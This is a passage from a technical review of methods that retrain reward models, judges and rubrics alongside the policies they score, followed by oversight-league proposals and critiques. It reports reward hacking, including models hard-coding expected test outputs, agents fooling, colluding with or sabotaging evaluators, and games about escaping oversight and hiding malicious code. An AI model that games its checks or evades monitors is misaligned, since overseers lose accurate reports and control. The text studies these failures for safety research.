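Suppose a good real video scores 1, a generated one 0.5 and a poor real one 0. The first term is 0.47 and the second is 0.5 × 0.31, for a total of 0.63. If the generator comes to match the good videos exactly, the judge can learn nothing more from the first term, as with the optimal discriminator of a GAN. The second term still trains the judge to score good videos above poor ones. It serves the same purpose as the human comparisons in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*.

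Retraining the reward model this way was not enough. In the runs marked "no anchor" below, Su and colleagues retrained the reward model but pushed the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9:

| Version | Training step | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 68% | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed reward model | 500 | 67% | 60.0 | 80.6 |
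| Retrained, no anchor | 300 | 90% | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Retrained, no anchor | 400 | 78% | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Retrained, no anchor | 750 | 19% | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 87% | 64.4 | 84.1 |

(The fixed-reward run here is a different one from the run in the first table. It lost image quality instead of motion.)

The unanchored version improved quickly and then collapsed into still videos. The retrained reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the fixed target of 0.9 and training kept pushing it for higher scores. CoRe uses a relative target. It stops pushing once a generated video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of generator updates. It also pulls the generated video towards the real one in the reward model's internal features. In a separate comparison, the share of moving videos stayed at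 69% with the relative target but fell to 57% with the fixed one. The pull towards real videos added another 12 to 15 points.

Su and colleagues explain that the generator was copying the camera and object movement in the real videos. Much of the gain in motion therefore came from imitating examples rather than from the reward model's judgement. They didn't report a run without the poor videos, so the experiments don't show how much the quality term contributed.

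CoRe raised the model's total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92, while the best rival method reached 84.78. On a newer version of the test, the score rose from 56.3 to 58.03, against 58.0 for the best rival. These small gains may not be reliable, because an appendix lists two runs of the full method whose six measures average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the model before training. The stronger result is that CoRe avoided the collapse, and it took about two hours on four graphics processors.

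### J-Zero's challenger, solver and judge

CoRe had good and poor videos to refer to throughout training. *J-Zero* describes a loop that has no reference examples and writes its own tasks, such as drafting a resignation email or planning a family trip to Paris. The challenger sets tasks, the solver answers them, and the judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Each round has three stages:

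1. The challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for repeating itself. If the solver averages 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, the challenger earns 0.6.
2. The solver learns to raise its scores, practising on the tasks where its answers' scores vary most.
3. The judge trains on new pairs of answers from the other two, using the same loss as for human comparisons.

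Labels based on the judge's own scores would only confirm its existing judgments, so the labels come from two other sources. In the first, the challenger and the solver answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the second, the challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver does each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer to the whole task in one attempt.

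The second kind of pair gives the judge examples of answers better than the solver can yet write. Without them, the judge would learn only to recognise the solver's current standard.

To test both assumptions, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better answer in each pair. It chose the solver's answer over the challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% in later rounds, probably because the tasks became hard for both. The assumption about subtasks was wrong at first. Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21% of first-round pairs and in fewer than half until the fourth round, but later in 70% to 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 55% of its first-round labels agreed with Claude's choices.

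The judge's biases can also enter the labels indirectly, because the solver learns to write answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates long answers, the solver will write longer answers than the challenger does, and the first kind of pair will train the judge to prefer longer answers. Pairs built from subtasks could have a similar bias, because answers assembled from several parts may tend to be longer.

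These are the average scores for a 4-billion-parameter solver. R-Zero, the earlier method that rewards agreement between a solver's own answers, is included for comparison:

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero beat R-Zero by an average of 4.2 points on the checkable tests and 8.0 on the open-ended ones across this model and one twice its size. With J-Zero, the smaller model improved for all ten rounds of training, whereas R-Zero peaked in the second. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off.

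Part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero comes from starting with a good judge. For the 4-billion-parameter solver, the frozen judge alone accounts for about two-thirds of that lead on checkable tests and almost half on open-ended ones. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large set of preference pairs. Those pairs were selected through "human-AI synergy," according to the title of the paper that introduced the model. J-Zero uses no outside data during training, but its judge starts with information that came partly from people.

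Language models also graded all the open-ended tests. About two-thirds of the smaller model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The smaller model's win rate rose from 6% to 29%. On creative-writing prompts graded by Google's Gemma 4, its win rate rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. The gains nearly vanished with a different solver, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose open-ended average went from 17.0 to 17.3.

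The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. This is the clearest sign that the judge itself improved, and it is evidence against the worry that the judge was simply learning to reward polish. By contrast, Adv-RM and similar attacks had left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

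### Rewriting the marking criteria

Another approach keeps the judge fixed and changes the instructions it follows. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single 8-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters uses each rubric to score the answers. The model trains for 50 steps on answering, then 50 on writing rubrics, and repeats the cycle.

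The rubric writer needs pairs with a known winner. EvoLM's main source is the model's own history: an answer written now counts as better than one written 20 to 100 steps earlier. The rubric's reward is:

0.7 × (score of later answer − score of earlier answer) + 0.3 if the rubric has the right format

If a correctly formatted rubric leads the judge to score the later answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, the rubric receives a reward of 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.51.

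Training made the rubrics more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained rubric put 80% of the weight on giving the area as 144, which even a small judge can check. But the model that writes the answers also writes the rubric, so if it gets the area wrong, the judge will reward the wrong number.

Li and colleagues compared the policies that different judges produced:

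| Source of reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on twelve tests | Policy's score on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, fixed | 86.4% | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics by the untrained model | 26.2% | 67.5 | 45.9 |
| Rubrics by EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3 | 42.2 |

The reward model that was by far the best at picking preferred answers produced the worst policy when used for training, and Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a training reward.

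EvoLM's advantage over rubrics from the untrained model is small, and most of the twelve tests cover maths, code, reasoning and knowledge. On AlpacaEval, the one open-ended test, its policy did worse than policies trained with rubrics from the untrained model or GPT-4.1. Some evidence suggests that EvoLM's rubrics moved closer to human standards. On health questions, they agreed with expert-written criteria about how to rank pairs of answers 58% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained model's rubrics.

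### When every answer gets the same score

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that EvoLM's fixed schedule wasted much of its training. They trained a model the same way and checked 100 prompts at five points. All the answers to a prompt received identical scores for 27% to 32% of prompts up to step 800 and for 44% at step 1,000, so the policy learned nothing from those answers.

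Identical scores can mean that the answers really are alike or that the rubric fails to separate different ones. Their method, RACE, measures how varied the answers are and treats each group accordingly:

| Scores | Answers | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Any | Trains the policy on the group |
| Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Discards the group |
| Nearly the same | Varied | Saves a pair of answers for training the rubric writer |

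RACE also drops the fixed schedule. It switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups get uniformly high scores, and switches back when the new rubrics stop improving.

For each saved pair, the answer that scored higher under the old rubric counts as the better one. The new rubric's reward is the better answer's new score minus the other answer's new score, divided by the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger, and limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose two answers scored 0.84 and 0.82 under the old rubric. If the judge scores them 0.86 and 0.82 under the new rubric, the reward is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. If the new rubric reverses their order, the reward is negative.

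This trains the rubric writer to favor the same answer as before, but more strongly. If the old rubric ranked the worse answer higher, a new rubric that corrects the mistake loses reward. When the old scores are exactly tied, an arbitrary rule picks the winner, although near-ties made up only about 5% of the pairs Chen and colleagues examined.

With RACE, the share of groups without a signal stayed at about 24% instead of rising. In almost all of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the rubrics were too easy to satisfy. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and RACE needed fewer updates to the rubric writer. The judge that applied the rubrics stayed frozen, as in EvoLM. None of the eight tests was open-ended, so the result provides little evidence about taste or style.

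### Where the information about preferences comes from

All five methods avoid new human labels, but each still relies on something that carries older information about what people like:

| Method | What it retrains | Assumed winner of each new pair | Source of information about human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Preference Optimization | Reward model | GPT-4's answer over the policy's | Old human comparisons and GPT-4 |
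| CoRe | Reward model | Good real video over a generated one | Existing labels for good and poor videos |
| J-Zero | Judge | Solver's answer over the challenger's, and combined answer over a single attempt | The reward model that the judge started as |
| EvoLM | Rubric writer | Later answer over an earlier one | What the model and the frozen judge already knew |
| RACE | Rubric writer | Higher-scoring answer under the old rubric | What the model and the frozen judge already knew |

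The differences matter most when the judge starts out wrong, for example by preferring careless answers to careful ones. In RACE, the careless answer in a saved pair has the higher score, so training makes the next rubric favour it more clearly. In EvoLM, the policy becomes more careless as it trains, so its later, more careless answers count as better than its earlier ones. J-Zero's solver also becomes more careless than its challenger, which again reinforces the judge's error. J-Zero's subtasks could correct the error if answering a question in parts leads to more careful work, but this isn't guaranteed.

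In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the old human comparisons would counteract the mistake in every round, provided they included both careful and careless answers. CoRe's labelled videos could do the same for a fault that appears among the poor ones. If the policy develops a fault that nobody has labelled, these two methods can catch it only when it also makes the output look unlike the reference, and the reward model will then penalise harmless or welcome novelty in the same way.

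## Oversight leagues: a proposal for keeping the evaluator ahead

A judge that retrains on a policy's latest outputs can learn to detect a new fault only after the policy has developed it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes reward hacking as an unequal contest between a learning system that may be powerful and a reward function that is "a static object" and can't respond. It suggests making the reward function an agent too, so that it could search for situations that the system rates highly but a person would label as bad.

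One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. A reward agent might find this case first, show it to a person, and learn that the behavior deserves no reward. The paper compares the idea to GANs and adds that the checking agent must be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". It doesn't explain how to achieve this.

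Paul Bricman described oversight leagues in *Hypothesis Subspace* (2022), a series of proposals from a research programme called Refine. An oversight league trains an agent (the generator) and an evaluator against each other, and gives the evaluator extra training meant to keep it ahead. Bricman reported no experiments.

### Why the evaluator has to keep learning

The proposal rests on five assumptions:

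1. Nobody will manage to define human values exactly before very capable AI arrives, so engineers will have to use an imperfect evaluator.
2. Capability lies on a single scale, and an agent far enough up it can fool any fixed evaluator.
3. People can't improve fast enough to do the evaluating themselves.
4. An agent can still learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it. Bricman's evidence is that GANs work even though one network is always somewhat ahead of the other.
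5. An agent that gets ahead even briefly can hide what it is doing and stay ahead.

If all five hold, the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agent, and mostly without human help.

### Five ways to train the two sides

People supply a fixed set of good examples at the start, and the agent's outputs provide a growing set of bad ones. Bricman lists five sources of training:

| Training signal | Who learns from it | What it uses |
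|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Both | The opponent's latest version |
| Past exploitation | Both | A mixture of the opponent's earlier versions |
| Future exploitation | Evaluator | Simulated future versions of the agent |
| Adversarial examples | Evaluator | Tiny changes to an input that cause the largest errors |
| Contrastive dreaming | Evaluator | Large changes to an input that raise its score the most |

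The first two borrow from AlphaStar's exploiters. As in AlphaStar, practice against older versions of the agent keeps the evaluator from forgetting tricks that the latest version no longer uses.

To guard against future exploitation, a program copies the agent and the evaluator into a sealed environment and tests a change to the evaluator. It lets the simulated agent train for several updates, then calculates how to adjust the change so that the agent finds less to exploit. For example, if the change marks down every answer over 500 words, the simulated agent may learn to pad its answers to 499 words, and the program would look for a better correction. The idea comes from unrolled GANs, in which the generator's updates took account of the discriminator's response. An oversight league reverses these roles by adjusting the evaluator to account for the agent's response, so the GAN results don't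 show that it would work.

Adversarial examples rely on changes too small to affect the correct label, so nobody has to supply a new one. For example, altering a few pixels can make an image classifier misidentify a dog, although a person would notice no difference. Some versions of adversarial training also give a proven limit on the evaluator's error within the permitted changes.

Contrastive dreaming allows large changes to an input. A program repeatedly alters the input to raise the evaluator's score, then trains the evaluator to score the result low. Bricman compares this to DeepDream, a technique that can raise an image classifier's "dog" score for a picture until the picture looks nothing like a real dog. An evaluator of clean rooms might give its highest score to a blank white image, and this training would teach it to distinguish whiteness from cleanliness.

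The weakness of contrastive dreaming is that it assumes the evaluator's highest-scoring inputs are bad. If the evaluator is already accurate, such an input may be an excellent outcome, and training would teach the evaluator to reject it. ReQueST ran a similar search for high predicted reward but obtained a label for each result.

Some of the practice might also be wasted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an agent can't necessarily give its reward model any input it likes, because it has to bring about a situation that results in that input. An evaluator could therefore spend much of its training on images that no agent could produce. This matters less for an agent that writes text, since its output goes straight to the evaluator.

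### Two evaluators that fit the same examples

Readers of the proposal objected that many different evaluators could fit the same human examples, and that nothing makes training choose the one people want. For example, suppose an agent answers medical questions. Evaluator A checks whether an answer is true, and evaluator B checks whether the reader believes it:

| Answer | Where it came from | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
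|---|---|---|---|
| True and believable | Human example | Good | Good |
| Nonsense | Agent | Bad | Bad |
| Falsehood that the reader sees through | Agent | Bad | Bad |
| Convincing falsehood | Not yet tried | Bad | Good |

Both evaluators are right about every answer so far, so the data give no reason to prefer A over B. If training happens to produce B, the agent can earn full reward with convincing falsehoods.

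The league might then correct B by treating everything the agent writes as a bad example, as a GAN does. But that rule also marks the agent's true answers as bad, so an evaluator trained with it can't learn to tell true answers from convincing falsehoods. Someone has to label the falsehoods, as the 2016 proposal assumed. Bricman conceded that pressure from the agent might not push the evaluator all the way to human preferences. He saw GANs as evidence on both sides, since their output comes close to the real data but keeps visible flaws.

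*(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, a follow-up by Bricman (2022), suggests a way to find such gaps. Engineers would draw several random samples from the human examples, allowing repeats, and train a separate evaluator on each. They could then search for inputs on which two evaluators disagree strongly, and ask people for more feedback where the results depend most on which examples were drawn.

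Suppose one of 100 human examples is a true answer that the reader refused to believe, and only A scores it as good. A sample of 100 drawn with replacement leaves that example out 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and training on that sample could produce B. The search could then find the convincing falsehood. But if the original set has no such example, every sample may produce B, and the evaluators will then agree on the wrong score. Bricman acknowledges that consistent results aren't necessarily good, but expects good results to be more consistent because human values seem fairly stable across time and cultures.

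### How far ahead the evaluator must be

A commenter disputed the assumption that capability lies on a single scale. An agent that fools a strong evaluator could still fail against a very weak one whose only rule is to reject any agent with exactly that agent's code. Almost every other agent could fool the weak evaluator, so no single ranking fits all three. Bricman called the assumption probably the most fragile of the five, but doubted that league training would produce such an evaluator. Something similar has happened in Go, however, where club players beat a program that beats KataGo.

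Experiments with language models also suggest that one scale isn't enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight, and rated each model separately in the two roles. In a debate game, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked. An evaluator's lead in general ability can therefore help much more in one task than in another.

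Even with a reliable scale, two of Bricman's assumptions pull in opposite directions. Engels and colleagues use the chess rating formula, in which an evaluator with a lead of L points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−L/400)). If contests are independent, this gives:

| Evaluator's lead | Evaluator wins a contest | Evaluator wins 100 in a row | Agent fails all of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
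| 0 | 50% | Almost 0% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 91% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| 800 | 99% | 37% | 92% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

If a single defeat could be catastrophic, the evaluator needs a lead of well over 800 points. But with that lead, all eight attempts fail in almost every group of eight, which causes disengagement if the agent learns only from fooling the evaluator. The agent could still learn if the evaluator also rewarded honest work or gave partial credit for attempts that nearly succeeded.

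### Collusion and sabotage

The commenter who disputed the single scale also asked whether the scheme only replaces the problem of aligning one system with that of aligning a pair. Bricman replied that the pair splits the work into two steps. Engineers first align the agent to the evaluator, which is easier because the evaluator is a program they can run at will, and then align the evaluator to people through examples. The second step contains most of the original difficulty. In a follow-up, Bricman accepts that the framing "shifts the problem" from specifying the right system to specifying a process that leads to it, in the hope that a process is easier to specify.

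The two learners might also cooperate, with the evaluator giving high scores to poor work. Bricman argued that this wouldn't pay because the game is zero-sum and the evaluator's own objective rewards accuracy. A simple version of the rewards shows a problem with the argument:

| Agent's output | Evaluator's score | Agent's reward | Evaluator's penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
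| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 1 | 1 | 1 if someone supplies the correct label |

The game isn't zero-sum, since in the first row the agent earns the maximum and the evaluator loses nothing. This is desirable because both sides do best when the agent does good work. In the last row, the evaluator is penalized for inflated scores only if a correct label comes from outside. Without one, both learners can do just as well on bad work. The original GAN objective is zero-sum, but it rewards resemblance to the human examples instead of quality.

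The agent's outputs are part of the evaluator's training data, so the agent could also sabotage the evaluator. Bricman recognised this risk and hoped that a large enough lead would prevent it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* instead describes a reward function that is trained in advance and then fixed. This stops the agent from influencing the training, but it also means the reward function can't learn about new faults.

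### Turner's criticism of optimising a grader

Alex Turner argued in 2022 against any design in which an actor proposes plans in order to get a high score from a grader. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike, but as the second child learns more about the mother, it discovers that she rates its plans more highly if they involve time near a gym teacher she has a crush on. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks.

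The problem grows with the number of plans. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring plan out of 10 is overrated by about 1.5 points, and the top one out of 1,000 by about 3.2.

Turner also considered making the actor and grader more capable together, as an oversight league would. Turner thought this wouldn't help because an actor that knows how the grader works can design plans to exploit it, and judging a plan may then be no easier than inventing one. Turner was about 90% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand such an actor, even if the grader is smarter by a reasonable margin.

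One reply asked what the alternative was. It argued that engineers who try to make an agent value diamonds may reward pictures of diamonds by mistake, and a capable agent will then fill the world with pictures. It added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't exploit its remaining errors. Turner answered that an agent that values diamonds will try to avoid being fooled about them, whereas an agent that values high scores will try to fool the grader. Another reply pointed out that searching for high-scoring plans may work well, in which case others will build systems that do it and researchers will need to make those systems safe.

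Turner objects to agents whose goal is a high score, not to training with scores, which might or might not produce such agents. But an agent can exploit its evaluator without wanting a high score. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, which is how students trained against a frozen discriminator learned to write enormously long answers. An oversight league would therefore need a robust evaluator during training, whatever goals the agent ended up with.

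*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that provides the system's training signal than one that only inspects the system, for example to check for hidden goals. Oversight leagues use the evaluator to provide the generator's training signal, which is the riskier of these two uses.

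### A Hacker and an Auditor

Adv-RM tested part of the proposal by retraining a reward model against its latest attacker. Beigi and colleagues came closer in 2026 by training an attacking policy, the Hacker, against a classifier, the Auditor, that reads a frozen reward model's internal activity. The Hacker's reward is:

R + λ log A

R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuinely good, and λ sets how much detection matters. With λ at 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 2.9 if A is 0.9 but almost nothing if A is 0.05. There is also a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

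The Auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred. Its bad examples are suspicious Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer. To find them, a program compares two directions in the reward model's internal activity, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the directions differ, the high score probably comes from something other than what people preferred. This test could mislabel an answer that is better for a new reason.

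As in a league, the Auditor trains on past attacks, but only those it still misses. The timing of its updates is almost the reverse of what Bricman proposed. To avoid disengagement, after a warm-up it learns only when the Hacker has been fooling it, so the evaluator repeatedly falls behind and catches up. This is acceptable because the Hacker is only a training partner that nobody deploys.

A new policy then trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of A, so suspicious answers earn little. One test measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code:

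| Training | Cheating rate | Programs that passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against a reward model | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen reward model with Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so its attacks were more useful for training the Auditor than for retraining the reward model. The Auditor stayed frozen while the new policy trained. Beigi and colleagues reason that an ordinary policy puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trained to avoid detection. The experiment therefore doesn't test an evaluator that has to stay ahead of a policy for as long as the policy learns. It also doesn't include future exploitation or contrastive dreaming.

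A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tasks also became 22.5% more likely to give in when a user disagreed with it, and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress other kinds. Practice on faults that a program can check might therefore help an evaluator with faults that are harder to check. But the researchers already knew how to measure all three faults in these experiments: cheating on tests, giving in to users and writing too much.
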